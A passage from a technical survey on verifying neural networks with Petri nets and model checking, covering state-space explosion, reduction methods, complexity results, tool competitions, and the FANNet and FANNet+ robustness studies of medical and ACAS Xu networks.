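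None of these is a safety property of the classifier, because none restricts which outputs the network may give for which inputs. Redirecting an arc in the output layer of the two-input inference net so that a sum of 0 led to a prediction of −1 would make the network output −1 for every input, but its net would still be 1-safe and would never get stuck. A safety property for the training net might require correct outputs for all four inputs after 100 epochs, whatever the starting weights. Tarraf and colleagues report no query of this kind.

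### A hundred epochs beside the reference network

They did compare the net with an ordinary software version of the same network. To stop the simulation after 100 epochs, they added a place with 100 tokens. They also attached an instrument that records the values in each calculation and counts epochs in a place that holds up to 100 tokens. The simulated net is therefore not 1-safe, unlike the verified one.

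Workcraft fired enabled transitions at random, and this random firing also set the starting weights and the learning rate. Tarraf and colleagues then gave the same values to the reference network. In the run they report, with a learning rate of 0.6, the average losses of the Petri net and the reference network started at the same level and stayed together until about epoch 3. After epoch 15, the Petri net's loss rose gradually towards the reference network's but ended roughly 10 percent below it.

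Both versions had the same starting weights, learning rate and examples, so a faithful net would have produced the same loss curve. The lower loss is therefore a sign of an unfaithful training net rather than of better learning, although Tarraf and colleagues describe the comparison as confirming similar behaviour.

They locate the discrepancy in the weight update but don't identify the fault. Rounding alone could cause it. Suppose a weight starts at −0.00000001, moves down by 0.6 and later moves back up by 0.6. In exact arithmetic it returns to its starting value, and the binary weight is −1. But a 32-bit number near −0.6 cannot represent a difference that small, so the weight comes back as 0 and the binary weight becomes +1. If the reference network kept more digits than the net, the two would continue with different weights. A misplaced arc in the update segment could also be the cause.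 The instrument records every bit of every weight before and after each update, which should show where the two versions first disagree.

The update segment had passed its own checks after Tarraf and colleagues split it into smaller parts. Those checks can show that tokens never pile up or get stuck, but a net that passes them can still compute the wrong function. Chan and colleagues later addressed this for the inference net with their query for wrong predictions. A similar query for training would search for a marking in which the updated bits differ from the correct value of w − η·g.

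### Estimates for larger networks

Tarraf and colleagues also estimate the size of a training net for three common datasets: KWS6 (six spoken keywords), MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR2 (small photographs in two classes). The table gives their totals in billions of places, transitions and arcs, with the number of weights in brackets.

| Dataset | 128 hidden neurons | 256 hidden neurons | Layers of 256 and 128 |
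|---|---|---|---|
| KWS6 | 1.13 (49,024) | 2.26 (98,048) | 3.00 (130,048) |
| MNIST | 2.34 (101,632) | 4.69 (203,264) | 5.41 (234,752) |
| CIFAR2 | 3.03 (131,328) | 6.06 (262,656) | 6.81 (295,168) |

Every total equals the number of weights times 23,053, apart from rounding. The smallest keyword network has 377 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and 6 outputs, which gives 377 × 128 + 128 × 6 = 49,024 weights and so 1.13 billion elements. The estimates grow linearly with the number of weights, although Tarraf and colleagues call the growth a combinatorial explosion. Doubling the hidden neurons from 128 to 256, for instance, doubles the size of the net.

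The figure of 23,053 elements per weight is itself doubtful. It comes from dividing the XOR net's 92,211 elements by four, the number of weights between the inputs and the hidden neurons. But the XOR net also has two output weights, and the estimates for the larger networks count output weights. Dividing by six gives about 15,369 elements per weight and reduces every estimate by a third, to between 0.75 and 4.5 billion elements. Even the smallest of these nets would be about 8,000 times the size of the one the group built.

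The estimates also assume a fixed size per weight, although some segments must grow with the number of inputs. The segment that adds two products has a transition for each of their nine combinations. Built the same way, a segment for the 784 inputs of an MNIST neuron would need 3^784 transitions, more than 10^374, which really would be a combinatorial explosion. Adding the products one at a time avoids this, because the running sum can take at most 1,569 values. The number of transitions per neuron then grows with the square of its number of inputs. That is faster than the estimates assume, but the net is still feasible to write down.

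## Why the number of states explodes, and what reduces it

A net small enough to write down can still have far too many markings to search. The size of a net is the number of places, transitions and arcs a program has to store, while its state space is every marking those transitions can reach. A 1-safe net with P places can have up to 2^P markings, so each extra place can double the total. This exponential growth is called the state-space explosion.

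### One neuron with D inputs

A single binary neuron shows how much faster the number of markings grows than the number of transitions. Suppose the neuron has D inputs and is built from the same pieces as Chan and colleagues' net. The loader sets each input through one of two transitions, so it needs 2D transitions. While it works, each input is independently unset, −1 or +1, so the loader can reach 3^D markings. For an image of 784 black or white pixels, 1,568 transitions produce about 10^374 markings.

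The part that adds the products takes 2^D transitions if it has one for each combination, as in the two-input net. A chained sum, which adds the products one at a time, needs far fewer. After k − 1 products the running sum has k possible values (−2, 0 and +2 after two products, for example). The next product has two possible values, so adding it takes 2k transitions. The additions run from k = 2 to k = D, which gives

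4 + 6 + … + 2D = (D − 1)(D + 2)

transitions in total.

| Quantity | Formula | D = 2 | D = 784 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markings while the inputs load | 3^D | 9 | about 10^374 |
| Transitions for a sum in one step | 2^D | 4 | about 10^236 |
| Transitions for a chained sum | (D − 1)(D + 2) | 4 | 615,438 |

With a chained sum, the whole 784-input neuron takes about 621,000 transitions, which a computer can easily store. The chain makes the net smaller, but the loader still has 10^374 markings.

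### Concurrency and free choice

Part of the growth comes from concurrency. If n steps are independent, each may or may not have happened yet, which gives 2^n markings. The steps can also occur in n! orders. Ten such steps give 1,024 markings and 3,628,800 orders.

In the two-input net, the twelve steps for one input can occur in 1,008 orders, but these orders pass through only 51 different markings. Each hidden neuron has seven stages: no product yet, only the first product, only the second, both products, the sum, the sign and the weighted result. Two neurons give 7 × 7 = 49 combinations, and the output layer adds two more. A search that records which markings it has visited does much less work than one that follows every order.

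Heljanko and Niemelä note in *Bounded LTL Model Checking with Stable Models* that if several transitions of a 1-safe net are enabled at once and share no input places, they can fire in any order and the net always reaches the same marking.

The rest of the growth comes from the free choice of inputs. D inputs with two values each give 2^D combinations, and these lead to different markings, so a proof has to account for all of them.

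The loader's 3^D markings combine the two. When k of the D inputs have values, there are "D choose k" ways to choose those inputs and 2^k ways to assign their values. Summing the product over every k gives 3^D. Which inputs are set first doesn't affect the network, so a good method should be able to ignore it.

### Fixing the order

Partial-order reduction does this by exploring only some of the orders. In the loader, the search can always set x1 first, then x2, and so on. It still tries both values of each input, so it visits 1 marking at the start, 2 after the first input, 4 after the second and 2^D after the last. The total is 2^(D+1) − 1 markings instead of 3^D, or 2,047 instead of 59,049 for ten inputs.

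Fixing the order of the multiplications reduces the number of states more. For any one input to the neuron, D multiplications have 2^D markings if they run concurrently, but D + 1 if they run in a fixed order. The reduction is valid as long as the query does not depend on the skipped markings. A query about the final prediction does not depend on them, but a query that looks for a marking in which x2 has a value and x1 has none would need the other orders.

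With 784 inputs, a fixed order reduces the loader from about 10^374 markings to about 10^236. This removes nearly all the markings added by concurrency, but leaves far too many to search.

### Unfolding the net

The unfolding that MPSat builds represents each firing of a transition as a separate event with its own history, and leaves events unordered if they don't depend on each other. It therefore represents D concurrent multiplications for one input as D events, without listing their 2^D markings or D! orders.

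Free choice of input values makes the unfolding grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Each input adds only two events, "set to −1" and "set to +1", which exclude each other, so D inputs add 2D events. But the transition *features_ready* can fire only when every input has a value. In the unfolding, the token showing that x1 has a value exists in two versions, one from each setting event, and so does the token for every other input. *features_ready* needs one version from each input, and every selection is a different history. The unfolding therefore contains 2^D copies of this one event, which is four copies for two inputs and about 10^236 for 784.

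The program keeps the unfolding finite by not extending it past cut-off events, which lead to markings the unfolding has already reached in another way. But the value places keep their tokens until the reset, so each copy of *features_ready* leads to a different marking and none is a cut-off. The histories reach the same marking only after the reset, when the neuron has processed all 2^D inputs.

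Redesigning the net can help in a special case. Suppose the net models one neuron with a chained sum and has no value places and no *features_ready*, so each multiplication starts when its own input arrives. Two histories with the same running sum then lead to the same marking, and the unfolding needs to continue only one of them. The number of events would grow roughly with D² instead of 2^D.

With a second neuron, two histories that produce the same sum in neuron 1 lead to different markings again. The second neuron has its own copies of the inputs, and while these wait to be multiplied, they preserve a record of exactly which values the first neuron has used. Deleting the value places also removes the record of the input, so a query can no longer compare the prediction with it.

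MPSat builds the unfolding before passing it to a SAT solver. The solver might be able to rule out most input combinations without trying them, but building the unfolding has already used time and memory on each one.

### Storing sets of markings

Symbolic model checking handles whole sets of markings at once. It often stores them in a decision diagram, which branches on one variable at a time and merges branches that continue in the same way. In the loader, the possibilities for x2 are the same whether x1 is unset, −1 or +1, so all three branches for x1 can lead to a single node for x2. With one three-way node per input, 784 nodes store all 10^374 markings.

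A single neuron is also manageable. To find its sign, the diagram only has to track the running sum, which has k + 1 possible values after k inputs. For D inputs, that takes at most D(D + 1)/2 nodes, or 307,720 when D = 784.

A layer of neurons is harder, because the diagram may have to track all their running sums together. With H neurons, there can be up to (k + 1)^H combinations of sums after k inputs, which is more than 10^28 for ten neurons and 784 inputs. The actual number may be much smaller, particularly if many inputs have the same weights, but a trained network is not guaranteed to have a small diagram.

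The order of the variables can also determine whether the diagram fits in memory. After loading, neurons 1 and 2 hold identical copies of the inputs. If all of neuron 1's copies come before neuron 2's in the order, the diagram needs 2^D nodes at the level between them, one for each combination of the D input values. Placing the two copies of each input next to each other means the diagram needs only a few nodes per input.

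Heljanko and Niemelä point out that some functions have no compact diagram in any order. Berthomieu, Le Botlan and Dal Zilio (2018), in *Petri Net Reductions for Counting Markings*, found the same limit in practice with a 26-place net that models the construction of several houses at once. The best symbolic tools could count its markings for no more than 100 houses, and even that took a lot of computing resources.

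Morard and Buchs (2026), in *Symbolic Model Checking using Intervals of Vectors*, encode a set of markings as a lower limit and a list of exclusions. For a net with two places, one such pair describes every marking with at least 2 tokens in the first place, except those with at least 8 in the first and at least 9 in the second. This set is infinite and includes (7, 7) and (10, 8). They report promising results on nets from a 2022 competition but expect the explosion to persist as models become more complex. Each place in a 1-safe net holds at most one token, so there are no long ranges for such an encoding to compress.

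### Limiting the number of steps

Bounded model checking looks for a violation within a fixed number of steps. It encodes the net's behaviour over those steps as a logical formula, adds the condition for a bad marking, and passes the result to a SAT solver. Heljanko and Niemelä explain that typical solvers need only polynomial memory, whereas decision diagrams can run out of memory.

The drawback is that finding no violation within 50 steps doesn't rule out one at step 51. A limit high enough for every 1-safe net grows exponentially with the number of places, so Heljanko and Niemelä consider the method best suited to finding bugs. For Chan and colleagues' net, which has 66 places, this general limit would be 2^66 firings, or about 7 × 10^19.

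A feed-forward network needs no such limit, because the length of its calculation is known. The two-input net predicts after about 15 firings: two to set the inputs, one for *features_ready* and twelve for the arithmetic. The neuron with D inputs takes 3D + 1 firings, or 2,353 for 784 inputs. If independent transitions fire together, as Heljanko and Niemelä allow, the neuron takes only D + 3 steps. A bounded search of that length is a complete proof for one pass, and if the reset restores the starting marking exactly, the proof also covers every later pass.

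This is probably the most useful of the methods for a network, but it makes the Petri net less necessary. Each transition can fire only at a known stage of the calculation, so the formula can leave it out at every other stage. The resulting formula is close to the neuron's equations, which one could give to the solver directly.

### Treating inputs alike, or ignoring details

A search can also save work by treating similar cases as one. *Referendum* (Kordon, 2017) describes a net with the same structure as the loader. Each of V voters is undecided until choosing yes or no, so there are 3^V + 1 markings, including the one before the vote starts. Ten voters give 59,050 markings. But the voters are interchangeable, so it is enough to count how many are undecided, chose yes or chose no. This reduces the markings for ten voters to 66 cases, plus the one before the vote.

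The inputs of a single neuron have the same symmetry. The neuron's sum depends only on how many products are +1, so D inputs give D + 1 cases instead of 2^D. For 784 inputs, that is 785 cases.

Exchanging two inputs to a layer leaves every sum unchanged for all input values only if each neuron gives both inputs the same weight. With 20 hidden neurons, an input can have any of 2^20 (over a million) weight patterns. If training produced anything like random weights, hardly any two of the 784 pixels would have the same pattern. Symmetry therefore makes a single neuron tractable but does very little to reduce the number of states in a network.

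Abstraction replaces the net with a simpler one. Some abstractions lose no information. Berthomieu and colleagues remove redundant places and transitions and merge other places, keeping an equation for each change so that they can recover the original markings. In the referendum, a voter's three places reduce to

undecided + yes + no = 1,

which has three solutions in whole numbers that are not negative. Multiplying the solutions for all voters gives 3^V without visiting a single marking. About 19 percent of the 627 nets that Berthomieu and colleagues tested reduced completely in this way.

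The rule that makes the referendum easy merges two of a voter's places, but it requires a transition that moves a token from one place to exactly one other. A "set" transition in Chan and colleagues' loader adds a token to a value place and another to each neuron, so the rule does not apply. Other rules might still simplify parts of the net.

Other abstractions deliberately discard information. Suppose a neuron's sum is 100 and the property allows any 20 of its 784 inputs to flip. There are more than 10^39 ways to choose 20 inputs, but a verifier does not need to check them individually. Each flip changes the sum by 2, so the sum cannot fall below 100 − 40 = 60, and the neuron must still return +1.

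Bound propagation applies the same idea to a network's equations, as with the maximum network, and has the same weakness. If the sum had been 30, the range would have been −10 to 70 and the neuron's result would have been undecided.

### How hard the general problem is

Complexity theory helps explain why none of these methods works on every net. *Parameterized complexity results for 1-safe Petri nets* (Praveen and Lodaya, 2011) summarises the known result that deciding whether a 1-safe net can reach a given marking is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class.

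The memory stays small because a marking takes only one bit per place, but the time can be long because the path to a marking can be long. For example, a 1-safe net can act as a binary counter, with two places and one transition for each bit. A 20-bit counter has 40 places and 20 transitions. It offers no choices, yet it needs 1,048,575 firings to get from all zeros to all ones.

Nets without a limit on the number of tokens are much harder to analyse. Almost every interesting question about their behaviour is EXPSPACE-hard, so the memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the net. *Behind the Scene of the Model Checking Contest*, by Amat, Amparore and colleagues, notes that reachability is still decidable. An algorithm for it therefore exists, even though such a net can have infinitely many markings.

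Verifying one pass through a feed-forward network is easier than the general 1-safe problem. To show that a counterexample exists, one can guess the D input values, run the net once and check the prediction. The run is short because each transition fires at most once. The transitions can fire in any order because, once the inputs have values, no two enabled transitions compete for a token. The search for a counterexample is therefore in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, as it is for ReLU networks. Researchers generally believe that NP is smaller than PSPACE.

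The hard part is finding the right guess, and proving safety requires showing that no guess works. That can still take exponential time, but the difficulty now comes only from the 2^D inputs, not from long paths through the net.

The argument requires a known limit on the length of the run, and a loop can remove that limit. Tarraf and colleagues' training net keeps updating its weights in a loop. For a property that concerns exactly 100 epochs, one could guess the starting weights and run the net that long. But if the property must hold however long training continues, no such limit is available. The net might pass through an enormous number of weight settings before one repeats, just as the counter passes through every number. Checking a guess could then take as long as the search that guessing was meant to avoid.

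### Nets with a simple structure

Some problems that are hard for Petri nets in general can be solved in polynomial time for nets that have choices but no concurrency, or concurrency but no choices. A neuron with free inputs has both choices and concurrency. Fixing the inputs removes the choices, and the remaining problem is only to run the network.

Praveen and Lodaya looked for structural measures of a net that might make the problem tractable when they are small. They drew a graph of the net's places and joined two places if the same transition uses both. The treewidth of this graph measures how far it is from a tree, and its pathwidth measures how far it is from a path. Many hard problems on graphs become manageable when these widths are small.

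For 1-safe nets they generally do not help. Praveen and Lodaya prove that reachability is W[1]-hard when the parameter is either width. This is strong evidence that no algorithm for it has a running time that is a polynomial in the size of the net multiplied by some function of the width. They prove the same hardness for benefit depth, which measures how many places a token in one place can eventually affect. Earlier work had already shown that limiting the number of interacting components does not help either.

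Such an algorithm exists for the vertex cover number, the smallest number of places that touch every connection in the graph, but the formula that expresses the property must also be short. The algorithm suits systems in which many simple components interact with a small core in a few standard ways.

A neural network needs a large vertex cover. In the loader, each input has its own transitions between its own places, so the cover must include at least one place per input. For a 784-pixel image, that means at least 784 places, and the algorithm's running time may grow extremely fast with this number. *features_ready* joins all the inputs in one transition, which makes the treewidth large too.

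### What current Petri net tools can handle

The Model Checking Contest compares general tools for Petri nets every year. In June 2026, six tools competed on 1,953 nets derived from 147 models (Kordon, Dal Zilio and colleagues, 2026, *Model Checking Contest, Results for 2026*). Each run was limited to 16 GB of memory and 30 or 60 minutes. One of the new models, of a supply chain, has up to 130,004 places. Tarraf and colleagues' training net, with 8,243 places, would not be unusually large in the contest.

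Under the rules of the Model Checking Contest (2026), tools in one category are asked to compute four numbers about each net's state space, including the number of markings. The best tool, tedd, returned 5,490 of the 7,812 values requested, or about 70 percent.

Tools do better when they only have to decide whether a net can reach a marking of a certain kind. Tapaal, the leader in that category, answered 60,138 of 62,496 questions, about 96 percent. According to *Leveraging polyhedral reductions for solving Petri net reachability problems* (2023), Tapaal combines partial-order reduction with simplification of the net, while its competitor ITS-Tools adds SAT and related solvers. Both can often answer a question without building the whole state space.

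Wrong answers were rare. Where enough tools agreed on a value to use it as a reference, ITS-Tools differed on three of 183,862 values and Tapaal on none. But Amat and colleagues explain that the organisers generate these questions at random because few models come with their own properties. A high score on random questions is weak evidence that a tool would correctly answer a question designed to find one rare wrong prediction.

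Some models in the contest have far more states than the loader for a 784-pixel image, and tools have still counted them. Berthomieu and colleagues took 12 seconds to count about 1.3 × 10^477 markings for the referendum with 1,000 voters. *Philosophers* (Hillah, 2011) lists an even larger count for a classic problem in which diners share forks with their neighbours. With 2,000 diners there are about 1.7 × 10^954 markings, which a tool counted in 2014.

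These counts are possible because the components interact little. Voters never interact after the vote starts, and each diner shares forks with only two others. Nets with fewer markings can be much harder to count. Berthomieu and colleagues needed 20 minutes to count the 1.37 × 10^11 markings of Peterson-5, a model of an algorithm that stops several processes from using a resource at the same time. No tool in the 2017 Model Checking Contest had counted them within an hour. The contest's *PhilosophersDyn*, a variant of the diners problem, lists 199,051 markings for ten diners and no count for 20.

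A fully connected network lacks the loose structure that makes the referendum easy. Counting the states of its loader alone would be no harder than counting those of the referendum, but every neuron in the first layer combines all the inputs, and every neuron in the next layer combines all the first layer's outputs. The contest does not directly measure how well the tools would handle such a network. Amat and colleagues sort the 132 models of the 2023 contest into 14 fields, from biology to transport, and none of the fields is neural networks.

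## A medical classifier as a Kripke structure

One research group has measured how state-space explosion affects the verification of real neural networks. *FANNet* (Naseer, Minhas and colleagues, 2019) used a general-purpose model checker, nuXmv, to find how much measurement error a medical network can tolerate. *Scaling Model Checking for DNN Analysis via State-Space Reduction and Input Segmentation* (Naseer, Hasan and Shafique, 2023) presented a much faster successor, FANNet+, and timed both on the same networks.

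One network uses five genetic measurements to distinguish acute lymphoblastic leukaemia (ALL) from acute myeloid leukaemia (AML). It has 20 hidden ReLU neurons and 141 parameters (weights and biases). The other uses 13 facts about a patient to predict whether blood vessels are narrowing. It has three hidden layers and 622 parameters.

The property is local robustness, with the distance given in percent. If the noise bound is 10 percent, each noisy input can rise or fall by up to a tenth of its value, and the diagnosis must stay the same. The network's noise tolerance is the largest bound at which this holds for every test patient the network classifies correctly. To find it, both frameworks start with a large bound and lower it until nuXmv finds no more counterexamples.

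### States with labels

A Kripke structure consists of states, transitions between them, and a label on each state that lists the basic statements true in it. Formally, it is a tuple

M = (S, I, δ, L),

where S is the set of states, I contains the possible initial states, δ contains the pairs of states (s, s′) for which the model can move from s to s′, and L gives each state its label. A Petri net becomes a Kripke structure if each reachable marking is a state and each firing is a transition. The two traffic lights give three states, with the labels {} (both red), {light 1 green} and {light 2 green}.

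Temporal logic expresses properties of the paths through such a structure. G φ ("globally") means that φ holds in every state of a path, and F φ ("eventually") means that φ holds in the current state or a later one. The safety property for the road crossing is G ¬(light 1 green ∧ light 2 green). For a classifier, if φ1 means "the output is the correct class", then G φ1 means "always correctly classified". A counterexample is a path to a state where φ1 is false.

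### One state for each combination of noise

FANNet builds a structure for one patient at a time. Suppose there are n ways to add noise to the patient's data and C possible classes. The structure has one initial state, plus one state for each pairing of a noise option with a class, which makes

1 + nC

states. The initial state can lead to any of the nC others, and each of those can lead to all nC, itself included, because the model may choose new noise. That gives nC + (nC)² = nC(nC + 1) transitions. For example, if each of two inputs either stays the same or rises by 1, there are four noise options. With two classes, the structure has 9 states and 72 transitions.

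FANNet compresses the steps inside the network into a single transition from the noise to the output, because those steps don't change which class label holds. Hidden neurons therefore have no states of their own.

This count includes states that the network cannot reach. A trained network gives one class for each noise option, so at most n of the nC output states are reachable. If all nC were reachable, G φ1 would fail for every network, since some of those states have the wrong class. The weights determine which states are reachable, and nuXmv still has to do the arithmetic to find them. The number of states therefore measures how many noise combinations there are, but not how hard it is to compute the output for each.

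In the heart-disease network, only the four inputs with continuous values receive noise. The noise is always a whole percentage, so a bound of 1 percent allows three levels per input (−1, 0 and +1 percent) and 3^4 = 81 combinations. The times in the table are averages for patients whose diagnosis did not change.

| Noise bound | Levels per input | Combinations (n) | States (1 + 2n) | FANNet's time |
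|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 3 | 81 | 163 | about 430 seconds |
| 2 percent | 5 | 625 | 1,251 | about 13,770 seconds |
| 10 percent | 21 | 194,481 | 388,963 | about 87,800 seconds |

The run in the last row took more than 24 hours for one patient, yet 388,963 states are few by the standards of the Model Checking Contest, so most of the time must go into the arithmetic and the tool's handling of it. The average time per combination is about 5 seconds in the first row, 22 seconds in the second and half a second in the third.

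Running the network on every combination would be far quicker. One run takes roughly 600 multiplications, so all 194,481 combinations take about 120 million, which an ordinary computer can do in about a second. For whole-percent noise, this exhaustive check would also be a complete proof.

Naseer and colleagues compared FANNet with exhaustive testing on the leukaemia network, and FANNet took significantly longer. They point out that FANNet's time and memory grew more slowly than those of exhaustive testing as the noise range increased, and conclude that model checking has the advantage on larger networks. But the experiment varied the noise, not the size of the network. The exhaustive testing program also stored every combination in a matrix before it started, which explains much of its memory use. A loop that generates one combination at a time would avoid this.

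### Three states and a longer formula

FANNet+ treats the noise on each input as an unknown instead of listing the noise combinations, and it merges all output states that have the same label. For C classes, this leaves 1 + C states and C(C + 1) transitions, or three states and six transitions for two classes. With more classes, the output states can be reduced to "correct" and "misclassified", so three states still suffice.

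The noise bound moves into the property, which becomes

G φ1 ∨ F ¬φ2,

where φ2 stands for "the noise is within the bound". Every path must either stay correctly classified or exceed the bound at some point. The only way to violate the formula is to misclassify the patient while the noise stays within the bound throughout.

On the heart-disease network, the times fell to between about 3 and 15 seconds. The longest run, at a bound of 10 percent, was nearly 6,000 times faster than FANNet's, which took 87,800 seconds. The largest speed-up, about 8,000 times, seems to come from the leukaemia network, where the time fell from about 2.4 hours to less than a second.

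Merging states is safe only if they have the same label and the same possible futures. Naseer and colleagues state their merging rule as a conjecture, for a model in which each of the two merged states leads only to itself. The rule clearly holds there, and it also holds in FANNet's structure as they draw it, because every output state can lead to every other.

The difficulty has not gone away, because three states cannot describe what the network does. To decide whether the model can reach "misclassified", nuXmv must determine whether noise values exist that satisfy

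|noise on input i| ≤ bound on input i, for every noisy input, and network(input + noise) ≠ correct class.

This is the constraint problem from the background section, with a condition for every ReLU neuron. The explosion now comes from the on-or-off combinations of the neurons rather than from the noise. The leukaemia network has at most 2^20 combinations, about a million, and small noise makes most of them impossible. Naseer and colleagues acknowledge that the new formula is harder to check but argue that the smaller model outweighs this. Their timings support the argument for small networks and small amounts of noise.

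They describe the change as a move from explicit model checking, which visits states one at a time, to symbolic model checking. But both frameworks use nuXmv, which the 2019 paper already describes as a symbolic model checker based on SMT solvers (SAT solvers extended with arithmetic). "Explicit" therefore refers to how FANNet wrote out the noise. The speed-up compares two encodings of the same problem in the same tool, and does not measure how a true explicit-state checker would perform.

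### What the noise revealed

The leukaemia network has a noise tolerance of 11 percent. It classified 32 of its 34 test patients correctly, and no noise within that bound changed any of those 32 diagnoses. The table gives the results at higher bounds, and the corresponding results for the 36 correctly classified patients in the heart-disease test set.

| Network | Noise bound | Patients whose diagnosis could change |
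|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia | 11 percent | 0 of 32 |
| Leukaemia | 20 percent | 3 of 32 |
| Leukaemia | 30 percent | 5 of 32 |
| Leukaemia | 40 percent | 8 of 32 |
| Heart disease | 2 percent | 5 of 36 |
| Heart disease | 5 percent | 8 of 36 |
| Heart disease | 8 percent | 10 of 36 |
| Heart disease | 10 percent | 13 of 36 |

The heart-disease network's tolerance is below 1 percent, even though 23 of its 36 patients keep their diagnosis at 10 percent. A single patient near the boundary between the classes determines the whole network's tolerance, so results for individual patients are more informative.

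The 11 percent figure has limits. In the 2019 experiment it assumes whole-percent noise, so it does not cover an error of 10.5 percent on one gene. Because the noise is proportional to the measurement, an input of zero receives none. The proof also covers only 32 particular patients, and another patient could lie closer to the decision boundary than any of them.

Both frameworks also collect counterexamples. After finding one, they add a condition that excludes it and search again, repeating this for five minutes. On the heart-disease network, FANNet found up to 117 counterexamples in that time and FANNet+ found up to 2,181.

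In the counterexamples for the leukaemia network, noise often changed the classification from AML to ALL but hardly ever from ALL to AML. About 70 percent of the training patients had ALL, and Naseer and colleagues think this imbalance probably biased the network. The heart-disease network had more balanced training data, at 55 to 45, and its counterexamples were less one-sided. Two networks are too few to establish the cause, but retraining the leukaemia network on balanced data would be an easy test.

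FANNet also looked for inputs that don't affect the diagnosis. It found no counterexample in which the fifth gene's measurement was too high, which suggested that the network was insensitive to such errors. FANNet+ collected more counterexamples and found a few in which that measurement was too high. The earlier conclusion had relied on a sample of counterexamples, but a model checker can settle the question directly. One search with the added condition "the noise on input 5 is positive" would give either a counterexample or a proof that none exists within the bound.

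### Lines through a five-dimensional space

The noise experiments start from one patient, while the safety rules for the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu cover whole ranges of distances, angles and speeds. ACAS Xu uses 45 networks, each with five inputs, six hidden layers and 13,305 parameters. FANNet could not check any of the rules within 24 hours. Naseer and colleagues warn that symbolic inputs alone don't help, because the formula may become too large to check.

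They first tried ordinary testing, using a regular grid of input values. This took a few seconds per network and found no violations, although Reluplex, an early constraint-based verifier for ReLU networks, found that 40 of the 45 networks violate the second rule.

Random input segmentation searches more of the space. It works in four steps:

1. Divide the range of each input into a few segments.
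2. Choose one input to vary, and pick a segment for each of the other four.
3. Fix each of those four inputs at a random value from its segment.
4. Let nuXmv search the full range of the varying input for a violation, then repeat with the next choice of segments or the next varying input.

For the first two rules, the five ranges have 3, 4, 4, 2 and 2 segments. If the first input varies, there are 4 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 64 choices of segments for the other four. Adding up the choices for all five inputs gives 352 searches, which can run in parallel. Each search covers every point on one line through the five-dimensional space of inputs.

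A violation found on any of these lines is real. But no finite number of lines can fill the space, so finding no violations on all 352 doesn't rule out violations between them. Branch and bound also splits the inputs, but it covers all of them. For the maximum network, the two cases were x2 at most 0.5 and x2 at least 0.5. Segmentation would have checked only one value of x2 from each half, such as 0.37 and 0.81.

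Naseer and colleagues argue that segmentation is sound because it only checks inputs that the rule allows. This guarantees that the method raises no false alarms, whereas soundness usually means that a method gives no false proofs. Searching only some of the inputs would normally risk a false proof. FANNet+ is still sound in the usual sense, but only trivially, because in this mode it never returns "proved". If it finds no violation, it reports only that.

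They do acknowledge that the method is incomplete. Elsewhere in the paper they distinguish verification from falsification, which looks for counterexamples but cannot show that none exist, and segmentation is falsification by that definition.

### Agreement with Reluplex and Marabou

Naseer and colleagues ran FANNet+, Reluplex and Marabou on four rules with a two-hour limit. They checked only whether the answers were consistent and did not compare how long the tools took. The table shows the answer counts for the 45 networks.

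| Rule | Reluplex | Marabou | FANNet+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 proved, 24 timed out | 28 proved, 17 timed out | 45 timed out |
| 2 | 40 violated, 2 proved, 3 timed out | 34 violated, 1 proved, 10 timed out | 34 violated, 11 timed out |
| 3 | 3 violated, 42 proved | 3 violated, 42 proved | 3 violated, 2 with nothing found, 40 timed out |
| 4 | 3 violated, 42 proved | 3 violated, 42 proved | 4 violated, 31 with nothing found, 10 timed out |

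FANNet+ did well at finding violations. On the second rule it found 34, as many as Marabou, and all were on networks where Reluplex had also found one. But FANNet+ could not produce any proofs, while Reluplex produced 107 and Marabou 113.

The extra violation of the fourth rule would be important if real, because both other tools had returned "proved" for that network. The rule applies only if the second input, an angle, is between −0.06 and 0.06. In the published counterexample, [1600, 3, 0, 1100, 720], the angle is 3. Unless that is a misprint, the rule does not cover this input, so the counterexample is not evidence against either tool. Naseer and colleagues say they confirmed the counterexample with Marabou's Python interface, but running the network on an input does not test whether the rule covers it.

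The claim that FANNet+ handles networks with about 80 times as many parameters as FANNet did is also based on the ACAS Xu experiments. On those networks, FANNet+ can only search for violations. The largest network for which it proved a property has 622 parameters, and each proof concerns small errors in one patient's data.

### Model checking since FANNet+

Few researchers have used this approach. *Model checking deep neural networks* (2025), a review of the field, compares twelve studies. Five model the network as a finite automaton, three use intervals of values, and only FANNet+ uses a Kripke structure. The studies also differ in their property languages and test data, which makes their results hard to compare. The review describes model checkers as "relatively underutilized" for neural networks and still lists state-space explosion as the first obstacle.

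Model checkers for ordinary software have not overcome it either. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tests eight software verifiers, several of which use model checking, on 912 small C programs with known correct answers. The programs range from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct answer for 11 percent of the programs and a wrong one for 3 percent. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Giving them explicit code for mathematical functions such as tanh made little difference.

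Automata extracted from recurrent networks, which carry a hidden state from one input to the next, have a similar problem. According to *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the usual methods for dividing that hidden state into discrete values scale exponentially with its number of dimensions.

Model checking has been more useful where the states describe the network's environment. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) checks small networks that choose actions step by step, for example to drive a taxi around a 5 × 5 grid. The tool COOL-MC starts from the initial state, runs the network to get its action, adds the states that can follow, and repeats this for each new state. The result is a Markov chain, which resembles a Kripke structure but gives every transition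 a probability. The model checker Storm then computes the probability that the network satisfies a requirement.

This approach avoids the constraint problem because it runs the network on only one concrete input at a time. A larger network makes each run slower but adds no states. However, the network's surroundings must have a finite, manageable number of states. Gross's largest example has 16,496, and the networks have at most two hidden layers of 32 neurons. *COOL-MC* (2026) applies the same tools to maintenance decisions for a group of bridges, and *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) extends the idea to networks that generate sequences.

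Following a sequence of decisions can reveal faults that checking each decision alone would miss. One of Gross's requirements is that the taxi must complete two jobs and, until then, never carry a passenger while it has less than 4 units of fuel. One network chose an optimal action in 98.4 percent of situations but satisfied this requirement with probability 0. Two other networks chose optimally in only 39 percent of situations, yet completed both jobs with probability 1, because they never reached the situations in which their mistakes would have mattered. A tool designed to follow sequences adds little for a classifier that makes only one diagnosis per patient.

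## Networks that run in time: spiking neurons and controllers

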